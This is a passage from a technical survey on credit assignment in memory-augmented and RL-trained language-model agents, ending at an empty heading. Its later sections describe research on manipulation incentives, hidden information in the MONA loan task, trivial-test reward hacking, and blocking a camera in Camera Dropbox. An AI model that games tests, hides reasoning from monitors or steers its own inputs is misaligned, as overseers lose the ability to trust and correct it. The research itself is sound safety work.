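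Gulcehre, Chandar and Bengio compared REINFORCE with the straight-through Gumbel-softmax in TARDIS, a memory with discrete addresses. Both versions learned copying and associative recall. In identifying 15 handwritten digits from about 600 pen strokes, the network had an error of 3.67 percent with REINFORCE and 3.09 percent with the Gumbel-softmax. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy was 82.4 percent with REINFORCE and 84.3 percent with the Gumbel-softmax. The bias of the straight-through gradient estimate evidently did little harm here, though *MuProp* (2015) found that an unbiased estimate clearly beat straight-through on some other tasks.

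Smoothing also gives up some of the speed that motivated the RL-NTM. To compute how the loss would change if the head favored another cell, the backward pass needs that cell's contents. This takes little computation when the head can only move one cell left or right, but if the head can jump anywhere, the backward pass has to read the whole memory. REINFORCE needs only the cell that the head visited.

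### The same horizon at a different price

Because the RL-NTM does not discount later rewards, an output at the end of an episode can adjust both the vector written at step 1 and the head move that followed. The vector gets a derivative for each of its numbers, while the move gets a single noisy score shared with every other action.

Designers often reduce this noise by discounting later rewards, which shortens the horizon. Andrychowicz and Kurach do this, as do Gulcehre, Chandar and Bengio when they train TARDIS with REINFORCE. Averaging over more episodes also reduces the noise, and it keeps the full horizon. Hung and colleagues note that the signal-to-noise ratio rises in proportion to the number of episodes. A write whose credit has ten times the variance therefore needs about ten times as many episodes.

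## Text memories written by language models trained with reinforcement learning

The RL-NTM was trained with a score-function gradient estimate for its head moves and backpropagation for its memory contents. When a language model stores its memory as text, the contents need the score-function estimate too, because each token is sampled and no derivative passes through the sampling step.

If the model writes a record of tokens w₁ to w_K, reinforcement learning moves the weights θ in the direction

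A · Σₖ d log p(wₖ | prompt, w₁ … wₖ₋₁; θ)/dθ

The advantage A measures how much better the outcome was than expected. A positive advantage makes the whole record more likely the next time the model sees a similar prompt, and a negative one makes it less likely. The designers choose which later outcomes count toward A and which writes A applies to.

### Comparing answers within a group

Most of the systems in this section can compute the advantage by group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model samples several outputs for the same input, each output i gets a reward rᵢ, and

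Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model samples four edits to the same memory bank, and only the first leads to a correct answer. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the first edit has an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. The group's mean reward serves the same purpose as the baseline in the one-bit example. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *MemPO* that this avoids training a second network to predict rewards. But if all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

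### Sharing one answer among many writes

The first systems of this kind, from 2025, differ mainly in how widely they spread a reward. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scores one edit at a time. A memory manager receives a new piece of information and some related records, then chooses among the same four operations as Mem0 (add, update, delete or do nothing). A separate answer model with fixed weights then answers a question from the edited memory bank. The edit earns a reward of 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly.

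In one example, Andrew has adopted a dog called Buddy and later mentions another called Scout. The untrained manager treated this as a contradiction and deleted the record of Buddy. The trained manager updated the old record to include both dogs, which made it possible to answer correctly how many dogs Andrew has.

With 152 training questions and an 8-billion-parameter model, Memory-R1 reached an F1 score (word overlap between an answer and the reference) of 45.0 on LoCoMo, compared with 30.4 for Mem0. This result also includes a trained answer model. A version that only imitated GPT-5 reached 42.8, so reinforcement learning added about two points over imitation. All the candidate edits start from the same memory bank, which makes the comparison between them fair. But because the question comes straight after the edit in training, no edit gets credit for a record that survives later edits.

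In *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a long document in chunks of 5,000 tokens and rewrites a 1,024-token memory after each chunk. Training computes a single advantage from the final answer and applies it to every rewrite. The training documents are about 60,000 tokens long, so the credit horizon is about twelve rewrites.

The 7-billion-parameter version of MemAgent answered 81.3 percent of questions correctly on documents of 7,000 tokens and 71.9 percent on documents of 3.5 million tokens, which take about 700 rewrites. Without reinforcement learning, accuracy fell substantially as documents grew. The trained model's accuracy also did not drop when one key fact was at the very start and another at the very end, so it had learned to carry a fact through many rewrites. But MemAgent's task is easier than keeping a general memory, because the model sees the question while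 it reads and can select relevant information.

*Mem-α* (Wang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2025) combines shared and individual rewards. The model builds a memory bank from a series of conversation chunks, and a fixed retriever and answer model then use the final bank to answer questions. All writes share the score for these answers and a small reward for keeping the bank compact. Each write also receives its own reward for valid format and for content that another language model judges appropriate.

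Removing the content reward lowered the average score from 0.642 to 0.543, a drop that Wang and colleagues call catastrophic. But the same 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.389 before training, so the remaining rewards produced about 60 percent of the gain. The content reward is a local objective like those in MERLIN and the Compressive Transformer, and Wang and colleagues combine it with credit from later answers.

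A score shared across a rollout (one complete sampled run) reinforces a useless write if the rest of the run went well, and penalizes a good write if something else went wrong. Li and colleagues therefore give each memory text in MemPO a second advantage, based on the probability that the model would produce the correct answer given only the question and that text. They can measure this in training because the answer is already known. A memory text that drops a vital fact gets a low score at that step, even if a later search recovers the fact. *DeltaMem* (2026) judges memory even closer to the write by comparing the bank after a session with a generated target state, so its reward does not depend on whether a record is useful later.

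### Rollouts that no longer share a bank

GRPO assumes that the outputs in a group answer the same input. This holds for Memory-R1's single edits but not over a long conversation, because each rollout's early writes change the memory bank that its later writes start from. Yan, Bahloul and colleagues designed the method in *Memory-R2* (May 2026) around this problem.

Suppose four rollouts have reached session 5. An undamaged memory bank from the earlier sessions adds 0.4 to the score, and a careful write in session 5 adds 0.2.

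| Rollout | Bank inherited from session 4 | Write in session 5 | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Undamaged | Careless | 0.4 | +1 |
| 2 | Undamaged | Careless | 0.4 | +1 |
| 3 | Damaged | Careful | 0.2 | −1 |
| 4 | Damaged | Careful | 0.2 | −1 |

GRPO would reinforce the careless writes and suppress the careful ones. If all four rollouts started session 5 from the undamaged bank, the careful writes would score 0.6 and the careless ones 0.4, so their advantages would have the correct signs.

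Yan, Bahloul and colleagues call the resulting credit noisy or biased. Noise is probably the larger problem. A baseline that does not depend on the write leaves the average gradient unchanged, so the effect of which memory bank a rollout happened to inherit should mostly average out over many groups. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can add some bias, but the noise is already serious with sixteen rollouts per conversation.

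Their remedy has two parts:

- **A global reward.** Sixteen rollouts process the whole conversation. For each session, the trainers take the questions whose evidence lies in that session, answer them from the final bank, and credit the score to that session's writes.
- **Local reruns.** For about half of the sessions, the trainers restore the bank that one rollout had just before the session, and run only that session again, four times. They ask the same questions right after the session and compare the four reruns with each other.

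Both rewards also penalize letting the bank grow too large. The local reward compares writes fairly, but it comes too early to show whether a record survives the following sessions. The global reward covers the whole conversation but still compares writes unfairly.

Neither reward handles deletions well. If an edit in session 5 deletes a record from session 2, the questions about session 2 fail, and the formula attributes the failure to the writes of session 2. The edit itself loses no reward unless a question about session 5 also needed the record. Memory-R2 relies on its prompt to prevent such deletions, instructing the manager to keep every fact unless new information contradicts it.

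The table shows results on LoCoMo with a fixed answer model. The last column shows what share of the conversation turns needed as evidence have no record in the bank.

| Training | F1 | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 49.67 | 6.72% |
| Plain GRPO, without local reruns | 46.62 | 10.20% |
| Without the curriculum | 24.12 | 46.50% |

The reruns added three points. They also gave the model a little extra training. In a conversation of 32 sessions, they add about 64 session runs to the 512 in the sixteen full rollouts. Because this increase is small, the fairer comparison plausibly caused most of the gain.

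The curriculum mattered far more. Training used conversations cut to 8 sessions, then 16, then 32, so the credit horizon grew in stages. When training started at 32 sessions with the same amount of computation, F1 on the validation conversation peaked at 0.47 and then fell to 0.27, while missing evidence rose above 70 percent. Yan, Bahloul and colleagues explain that early mistakes spread through the memory bank and make later credit harder to assign. The RL-NTM had also needed a curriculum, and in both systems training with a long credit horizon helped little until the model could handle a short one.

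The training set contained only two conversations with 328 questions, but the trained writer improved results on three other benchmarks, so it had learned more than the facts those questions covered.

### Credit traced to the evidence

In *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (October 2026), Fei, Kang and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent train a model to write memories inside three existing frameworks (Mem0, MemOS and Tencent's own Hy-Memory). The model first learns from a larger Tencent model, which scores the tokens the smaller one writes, and is then trained with reinforcement learning.

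Reinforcement learning uses windows of up to five consecutive chunks. Each chunk is about ten turns of conversation, and a turn is one request and its response. Eight rollouts start from copies of the same bank, and each updates its copy as it works through the window. The framework then retrieves records for a set of questions, a fixed answer model answers from those records alone, and a fixed judge grades the answers. Only the writer is trained, so any improvement in the answers has to come from changes to the bank.

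The questions are either probes or outcome questions. Each probe tests facts introduced in a single chunk, and some probes are traps that check that the writer did not store greetings or generic encouragement. Each outcome question combines facts from several chunks, and the judge separately grades how well the answer recovered each chunk's facts.

For instance, suppose chunk 1 gives the date of a move, chunk 4 gives the start date of a new job, and the question is how much time passed between them. If the answer has the job date right but lacks the date of the move, the memory write for chunk 4 gets credit and the write for chunk 1 does not. MemAgent's method would give both writes the same advantage.

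The score for chunk t is

s[t] = Σₖ≥ₜ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · probe[k] + 2 · outcome[t] − 0.3 · growth[t]

where growth[t] penalizes a write that enlarges the bank too much. The discount γ controls how much of the later chunks' probe scores an earlier write receives. Fei and colleagues set it to 0, which leaves only the chunk's own probe score, since they rely on the outcome questions to carry delayed credit and regard later probe scores as noise. A chunk with a probe score of 0.8, an outcome score of 0.5 and a growth penalty of 0.1 then gets 0.8 + 1 − 0.03 = 1.77.

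Training with γ = 0 is less myopic than the formula suggests, because all the questions come after the last chunk of the window. A record from chunk 1 therefore has to survive up to four more chunks of edits to earn its probe score. If an edit in chunk 4 destroys the record, the reward for chunk 1 falls, as in Memory-R2. Fei and colleagues partly correct for this with probes about changes, which test whether the bank holds both the new state and the one it replaced.

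GRPO then compares the eight rollouts chunk by chunk, so one rollout can have the best write at chunk 2 and another at chunk 4. The rollouts' banks differ from the second chunk on, so the comparison is unfair again, but only until the window ends. The trainers then keep the bank with the highest total score and start all eight rollouts of the next window from it.

Hy-Memory averaged 55.49 percent across four frameworks, including one it had not trained on. The base model averaged 47.66 percent, and Claude Opus 5 averaged 54.62 percent when used as the writer. Hy-Memory's large lead over the base model combines the effects of learning from the larger model and of reinforcement learning. Fei and colleagues ran no ablations, so it is unclear how much tracing credit to chunks contributed. They also caution that an answer containing the right fact does not prove that a particular write caused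 it.

### The same cut as in truncated backpropagation

Fei and colleagues acknowledge that credit in their method stops at each optimizer step, so a mistake in a memory bank from an earlier step "cannot receive retrospective gradient". This is the same structure as truncated BPTT, although their method computes no derivative through the memory.

| Truncated BPTT | Hy-Memory |
|---|---|
| The network runs for a stretch of L steps | The writer processes a window of up to five chunks |
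| The state carries over into the next stretch | The winning bank carries over into the next window |
| A later loss sends no gradient to steps before the cut | A later answer gives no credit to writes in earlier windows |
| The same weights act in every stretch | The same model writes in every window |

In Hy-Memory, the comparison within the group serves the same purpose as the stop-gradient. If two rollouts in window 4 would score 0.9 and 0.7, but a fact missing since window 1 lowers each score by 0.3, they score 0.6 and 0.4 and their advantages do not change. The missing fact affects every rollout equally, so its effect cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean.

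Comparing rollouts that share a memory bank is fair, but it cannot be used to judge the writes that produced the bank, because the rollouts have those writes in common. To credit an old write, the trainers have to compare rollouts in which that write was different, and by then the banks have diverged in other ways too. Memory-R2 makes both kinds of comparison, while Hy-Memory makes only the first kind beyond the length of a window.

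Hy-Memory's cut is stricter in one respect than the cut in truncated BPTT, which could still train the decaying memory to retain old content. Hy-Memory's outcome questions may draw on facts from earlier windows, but Fei and colleagues mark these facts as history that cannot earn credit for a current chunk. Apart from the probes about changes, a writer in window 4 therefore earns no credit for keeping a record from window 1 intact.

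### A boiler model needed three windows later

Suppose a user talks with an assistant over four windows.

1. In window 1, the user complains about heating bills and mentions in passing that the boiler is a Norvik 24. The writer can record the model name or only the complaint.
2. In windows 2 and 3, the conversation is about other things.
3. In window 4, the boiler breaks down, and the assistant needs the model name to order a part.

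In Hy-Memory's training, recording the boiler's model name can earn a reward only at the end of window 1. The model that creates the probes sees the current chunk and the facts from the two chunks before it, and the trainers keep at most three ordinary probes per chunk. Recording the name can be rewarded only if one of these probes tests for it or an outcome question in the window uses it. Any reward comes long before anyone needs the name, and the breakdown in window 4 doesn't change it. By then, training has already updated the weights on window 1.

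Suppose each window in Memory-R2's training is one session of a single conversation, and answering a question requires the boiler's name, which appears in session 1. The global reward tests the question on the memory bank left after session 4 and credits the writes made in session 1. The writer gains only if it recorded the name and the record survived. A local rerun of session 1 would test the question right after that session and miss any later loss of the record.

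The table compares the systems on this timeline, assuming that training includes a question about the boiler.

| System | Where the window 1 write gets its reward | Does its use in window 4 count? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-R1 | A question asked right after the edit | No |
| MemAgent | The final answer, shared by all rewrites | Yes |
| Mem-α | Questions on the final bank, shared by all writes, plus its own format and content checks | Yes |
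| Memory-R2, global reward | Session 1's questions, asked of the final bank | Yes |
| Memory-R2, local reruns | Session 1's questions, asked right after session 1 | No |
| Hy-Memory | Questions asked at the end of window 1 | No |

Each "yes" holds only if all four windows belong to the same training conversation, and it does not measure the strength of the signal. MemAgent gives a useful rewrite the same reward as every other rewrite in the rollout, whereas Memory-R2 narrows the credit to one session.

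The model may still record the boiler if the answer is "no". Many of Hy-Memory's probes test whether the written memory keeps exact names, numbers and versions. A model that learns from these probes to record product names will probably record the boiler's too, just as the Block-Recurrent Transformer recalled names at distances that no training gradient had covered. The method has more trouble with details that look unimportant in their own window and matter only because of a later event.

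### Credit from one attempt to the next

For many agents, such as the memory manager in *Memory as a Controlled Process*, the horizon ends with the task. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) extend credit across that kind of boundary with LaMer, a form of meta-reinforcement learning. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent to get better at learning a new task.

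LaMer gives the agent up to three attempts at the same problem. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. By default, the following attempt starts with the earlier attempts and reflections in the prompt. An action in attempt n earns the return from the rest of that attempt plus a discounted share of the later ones:

G⁽ⁿ⁾ = g⁽ⁿ⁾ + Σₘ>ₙ γᵐ⁻ⁿ · g⁽ᵐ⁾

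With the default γ of 0.6, a reward of 1 for success on the third attempt adds 0.36 to the return of an action in the first. A first attempt that fails but uncovers useful information can therefore be worth reinforcing. Training also rewards the reflection itself according to the result of the next attempt, so this text memory gets direct credit from an episode that began after the agent wrote it.

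The table compares LaMer with the strongest ordinary method, which trains on independent attempts. Both use the same 4-billion-parameter model. The figures are success rates in percent on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), MineSweeper and Webshop (a simulated online store).

| Task | First attempt, ordinary | First attempt, LaMer | Within three attempts, ordinary | Within three attempts, LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
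| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than the comparison method on the first attempt but much better by the third. This pattern would be expected if the agent had learned to use an early attempt to gather information. Both methods used the same number of attempts per training update, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because its attempts have to run one after another.

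The comparison does not isolate the effect of assigning credit across attempts, since ordinary training also never included reflections from an earlier attempt in the prompt. Varying γ is a cleaner test, and raising it to give distant rewards more weight did not always help. A value of 0.6 worked best on Sokoban and Webshop, and 0.9 worked best on MineSweeper, where the hidden cells make early exploration more valuable.

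Much of the memory's benefit came from the written reflections. Success on Sokoban was 34.8 percent when the memory held only the record of past attempts and 56.4 percent when it held only the reflections, which was slightly better than with both. The pattern was similar on MineSweeper, at 69.5 percent with only the record and 80.5 percent with only the reflections, but the gap on Webshop was small.

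LaMer's horizon is still short. Every attempt starts from the same initial state of the same problem, and credit assignment ends after the third attempt. A reflection therefore earns no reward for helping with a different problem later.

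## Whether blocking the gradient makes a system indifferent to its own future inputs

A short credit horizon limits how well a system learns to write for later use, which some AI safety researchers see as an advantage. A system with a memory partly determines its own later inputs, so it could use the memory to make later tasks easier to score well on. For example, an agent could leave itself a note that a user doesn't mind skipped checks, and its later work would then look finished sooner. If later rewards train the writing, they may reinforce such notes. These researchers hope that if no later loss or reward trains a write, the system will not learn to steer its own future through it.

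### A cost now and a gain that goes elsewhere

Abram Demski (2019) argues in *Partial Agency* that supervised learning, which trains a network on examples with known answers, gives manipulation no lasting reward. Suppose the network can make a later question easier by giving a slightly worse answer to the current one. The loss on the current question penalizes the manipulation. The lower loss on the later question reinforces whatever part of the network answered it, which need not be the part that made the question easier.

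Let m, between 0 and 1, be how strongly the network manipulates at step 1, and e how strongly it exploits the easier question at step 2. Manipulating adds 0.1 · m to the loss at step 1, and exploiting the easier question subtracts 0.5 · m · e from the loss at step 2. With m and e both at 0.5, the derivative of the total loss with respect to m is 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15, so training with the full gradient would strengthen the manipulation. Training on one question at a time uses only the step 1 derivative for m, which is +0.1, so the manipulation weakens. The step 2 loss strengthens e at first, but once m reaches 0, exploiting no longer lowers the loss.

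Demski calls this partial agency, because the training optimizes through some channels of influence and ignores others. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, usually tracks how an action affects later rewards. One commenter attributed the effect to the assumption that training examples are independent samples. Demski replied that it also appears in Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis and does not assume independent samples. If the leading hypothesis makes bad predictions now that cause later data to be easy to predict, a second hypothesis can predict the later data just as well without having made the bad predictions. The second hypothesis gains weight until the first has too little influence to keep affecting the data this way.

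### When the same part does both jobs

The argument depends on the penalty for manipulation and the gain from exploitation affecting different parts of the network, but Demski acknowledges that they may affect the same parts. Suppose a single weight w sets both the manipulation and the exploitation. When the system trains on one question at a time, the derivative of the loss with respect to w is 0.1 − 0.5w. This is −0.15 at w = 0.5, so the manipulation grows, and +0.05 at w = 0.1, so it shrinks.

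Demski considers this situation fragile, because other parts of the network can learn to give the easy answer without incurring the loss at step 1. He compares them to parasites. Suppose a second weight p exploits the easy question but does not change step 1, and the network gives the easy answer if either part produces it. The derivative for w is then 0.1 − 0.5w(1 − p). With w = 0.5 and p = 0.8 it is +0.05, and the manipulation disappears.

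However, the parasite removes the manipulation only if it develops early enough. If training starts from w = 0.5 and p = 0 and takes small steps, w reaches 1 when p is only about 0.21. The first part then always gives the easy answer, so increasing p further brings no improvement, and the manipulation stays. Whether blocking credit removes a manipulative habit can therefore depend on what else the network has already learned. Demski describes the post as very rough intuitions and leaves open whether the argument can be formalized.

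A second objection concerns inner optimizers, learned models that themselves search for actions that serve some aim. Demski agrees that the argument does not rule them out. An inner optimizer is one coherent structure, so the gradients from both steps would reinforce it. Simpler parts of the network also could not easily exploit a strategy they can't follow. An inner optimizer could give shortsighted answers throughout training even if its aims concern later events.

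Wei Dai raised a different problem in the comments. A supervised model could learn to minimize the number the computer stores as its loss, and once capable enough it might overwrite that number. This would take a single step, so training on one step at a time would not prevent it. Another commenter thought this unlikely because such an aim requires a detailed model of the computer, and training tends to find simpler aims first. Demski accepted that shortsighted training may be a weaker condition than training that changes only the answers, not the world.

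A third exchange was about evolutionary algorithms, which keep whole models that score well and discard the rest. A commenter suggested that they might preserve a parameter value that hurts performance now but helps later. Demski doubted that the effect would last, and the commenter later withdrew the argument. Demski's later post, *The Credit Assignment Problem*, distinguishes methods that can run a whole strategy and compare total scores from systems that learn while they act. Only the latter need to work out which action earned which reward, and Demski's argument was about them. In practice, developers often combine the two approaches by letting several systems learn and keeping the best.

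### A one-bit memory that the agent pays to set

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested that combination. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. They call an incentive hidden if some behavior would improve performance but the learner does not learn it, even with enough capacity and training.

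In the main test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. That action works as a one-bit memory. The agent never observes the bit, but the reward depends on it.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the present reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A learner that counts only the present reward should nevertheless defect. Krueger and colleagues want it to defect here, since cooperation would show that it had learned to give up present reward to improve its own future inputs.

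REINFORCE with all later rewards discounted to zero passed the test and almost never learned to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent, judged by their reward on the interval's last step. Each learner still discounted later rewards to zero, but with large populations and short intervals the learners often cooperated.

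Selection can do this even when it compares a single step's reward. A learner that switches from cooperating to defecting earns 0.5 once and then −0.5 on every later step it defects, while a steady cooperator earns 0. Most comparisons therefore favor the cooperator. To check whether the length of the interval also matters, Krueger and colleagues replaced the selection step with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximized the summed reward over an interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

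A supervised version gave similar results. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so predicting zero for both minimizes its immediate error. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes all of the other's variance on the next step. Ordinary gradient descent did not learn to do this, but population-based training with large populations often did.

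### Failure without an outer loop

When Krueger and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent without selection, again giving later rewards no weight, it failed in 10 of 30 runs by learning to cooperate most of the time.

The explanation is that the memory is correlated with the present action. An agent that repeats itself mostly defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5, and mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0. Its estimate of each action's value therefore mixes the effects of the present and previous actions, which can make defecting look no better than cooperating. In the failed runs, both estimates stayed around −0.07. The failures occurred only when the agent started with one artificial memory of an unrewarding defection and a first state in which it had just cooperated; otherwise, it always learned to defect. But the failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, so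 a discount of zero did not by itself guarantee shortsighted behavior.

### Giving the benefit to another learner

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy they call context swapping. Several learners rotate through an equal number of copies of the environment, switching copies at every step. A learner that cooperates still gives up immediate reward, but the next learner to arrive in that copy gets the benefit. Because selection compares learners with each other, cooperating with swapping in place lowers a learner's chance of being copied.

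Swapping brought cooperation down to nearly the level without selection, except in small populations with short intervals, where it still reached 20 percent with 10 learners and selection at every step. With swapping, no Q-learning run ended up mostly cooperating. For agents with text memories, the equivalent would be to have each competing writer pass its memory bank to a different writer. That would work only if the competitors differ, since an agent that inherits a bank from an identical copy loses nothing.

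Swapping failed in a more elaborate test, a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article raised a user's interest in similar ones, and users who saw articles they disliked visited less often. The recommender learned only to predict clicks. Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training improved accuracy faster and also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among learners with the same accuracy, population-based training caused extra change only when accuracy was above 60 percent. Swapping did not noticeably reduce the change. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuited to this case because the simulated audiences drift apart, so a learner moved between them needs different predictions for each.

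### Cutting credit between an agent's steps

Researchers at Google DeepMind later cut credit on purpose in reinforcement learning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, aim to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action at step i with

rᵢ + γ rᵢ₊₁ + γ² rᵢ₊₂ + …

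MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, credits it with

rᵢ + aᵢ

where aᵢ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer expects to help.

One of the three test environments uses a small text memory. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a loan application and writes a summary without the applicant's nationality. It then accepts or rejects the loan based on the summary alone. A second model penalizes any reference to nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicts the rewarded decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70 percent of the time. The agent receives 1 for making the rewarded decision and −1 otherwise, so an agent that doesn't use nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

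The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than is possible without using nationality, although the summaries did not mention it. The model had learned to encode nationality in the tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in an application, the agent's reward fell sharply, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent scored about as high as is possible without nationality, and the change did not affect it.

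Both agents received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the decision also counted toward the summary. The comparison is therefore unusually direct evidence that assigning credit across a memory can train an agent to pass hidden information to its own later step. Early in training, the ordinary agent's summaries influenced an untrained copy of the model nearly as well as they influenced the agent itself. Later, the agent's two steps adapted to each other, and it decoded its summaries better than the untrained copy could.

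The penalty for mentioning nationality did not cause the hiding. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, and the result hardly changed. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

In the second environment, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. The reward for writing the tests depends on whether they are correct but not on how much they cover. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times, then code that passed it without solving the problem. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

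The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block its view with one box and then earn reward for pushing both in. Blocking the camera brings no reward until later. A follow-up paper, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), reports from the released data that ordinary training produced this hack in 91.5 percent of cases and the intended behavior in 7.7 percent, while MONA produced no hacks and the intended behavior in 99.9 percent.

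### How much foresight the overseer has to supply

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA learns an optimal policy if the approval equals the true future value of each action under optimal play. Any loss of capability therefore comes from the limits of the overseer's foresight. They cite a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, both for this reason and because they judged that reward hacking in those systems could be managed by other means.

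*Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a planner that chooses experiments by counting only the information it will gain within a fixed number of steps. If building a tool first yields information one step beyond that limit, the planner assigns it the same value as an action that uses the same resources and does nothing. The paper shows that for any factor, however large, there is a problem on which this short horizon makes the planner use at least that many times the resources needed.

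Reward hacking returns when approval depends too closely on outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from it. The agent soon learned to put nationality into the tone of the summary again, because the frozen copy responded to it. The summary received no reward from the agent's own later step, but the approval carried the same information. An overseer therefore has to base approval on what they expect to happen, without seeing the outcome.

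An overseer can also expect the wrong things. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) raises an objection by Richard Ngo with Lindner, a MONA researcher. An overseer who approves the first paragraph of a book has to imagine how the book will continue. If the imagined book is misleading and the overseer doesn't notice, the approval rewards the agent for a long-term plan that nobody would want.

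Heath replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with classifiers trained to recognize intended and hacked behavior. The best version never hacked, but it showed the intended behavior only 11.9 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack. Heath also trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most settings only once. The experiment does show that removing later rewards is the easy part of the method, and that a learned substitute for those rewards may be too weak to train the agent.

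### How credit gets around the block

A blocked gradient closes one route from a later result to an earlier write. Several others can remain open.

When weights are shared across steps, a loss at a later step also changes the weights the writer uses. In the Othello network, researchers estimated that this contributed more to features useless for the present move than later losses acting through attention did. Those features were helpful rather than manipulative. The argument that shared weights could also produce manipulation rests on Demski's coincidence case, in which one weight does both jobs. No experiment described here has shown this in a large network.

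**Selection among systems.** The experiments with population-based training are direct evidence for this route. Developers create it whenever they compare checkpoints (saved versions of a model) by long-term performance and keep the best. Selecting memory banks, by contrast, copies records without changing the writer's weights. Hy-Memory, for example, chooses which bank to keep using scores from the window that just finished. If developers chose banks by their usefulness months later, records that proved useful later would survive, but the writer would not become more likely to produce them unless it also trained on those banks.

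Training a model on its own successful transcripts can carry credit from an outcome back to an earlier note, even though every token has its own immediate loss and no derivative crosses the memory. Suppose an agent writes note A or note B equally often, and its task later succeeds 80 percent of the time after A and 20 percent after B. If the developers train the model to predict the text of only the successful runs, note A appears in 80 percent of the training transcripts, so a model that imitates them exactly will write A 80 percent of the time. After a second round, the figure is 94 percent. The first update points in the same direction as a score-function estimate with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. This example shows the direction of the effect but not its size in practice, which the experiments on MONA and hidden incentives did not measure.

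A stop-gradient added during later training doesn't remove abilities the model already has. Some language models choose a rhyme well before they write it, and an agent built on such a model might also plan through its notes. Whether further training removes this habit depends on whether the habit lowers the immediate reward. When Farquhar and colleagues started MONA from a Camera Dropbox agent that always hacked, training removed the hack in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. If manipulation had not lowered the immediate reward in the two-step example, the derivative for m would have been 0 and m would have stayed at its initial value. Lindner similarly explains that if trivial tests earned the same first-step reward as good ones in the test-writing task, training would not push the model away from them, and the outcome would depend on what the model tended to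 write at the start.

### No pressure along one path

A stop-gradient on the memory removes all direct training pressure on the write along that path. In reinforcement learning, leaving later rewards out of an action's credit does the same. Farquhar and colleagues write that a MONA agent's training objective gives it no incentive to choose its present action to control later states or rewards. They add that multi-step hacks may still occur, since the first step of one may happen to earn high approval for other reasons.

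The memory can still influence later steps. Krueger and colleagues note that a recommendation system with no incentive to change its users' preferences may still change them as a side effect, and that it has no incentive to keep them as they are. Similarly, a writer behind a stop-gradient may write something that strongly steers its own later inputs, and no later loss will directly encourage or correct this.

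Inspecting the gradient can therefore confirm that a path carries no training signal, but testing whether the memory steers later behavior requires an intervention. Modeled on the loan experiment, this test would change a single fact before the write, keep everything else the same, and check whether the decision after the read changes.

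## Should the agent's boundary be drawn where credit assignment stops?

An agent's boundary divides what counts as the agent from what counts as its environment, and a memory makes it hard to place. If a language model keeps a file of notes, the agent could be the model alone, with the file in its environment, or the model and the file together. The boundary might seem to belong where credit assignment stops, because training can fit a memory's writer and reader to each other only if credit passes between them.

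The proposal has two versions. In the derivative version, the agent ends where derivatives stop, so an NTM's memory matrix is part of the agent and a text file is not. In the credit version, the agent ends where credit of any kind stops, so a text file is part of the agent in Memory-R2, where later answers train the writer, but not in Mem0, where nothing trains the writer.

There is no standard definition of an agent that settles where to draw the boundary. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the field has a canonical mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but none of an agent, and that this makes the boundary harder to study. The best available test of a proposed boundary is whether it gives sensible answers in cases where people already agree.

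### Lines that designers already draw

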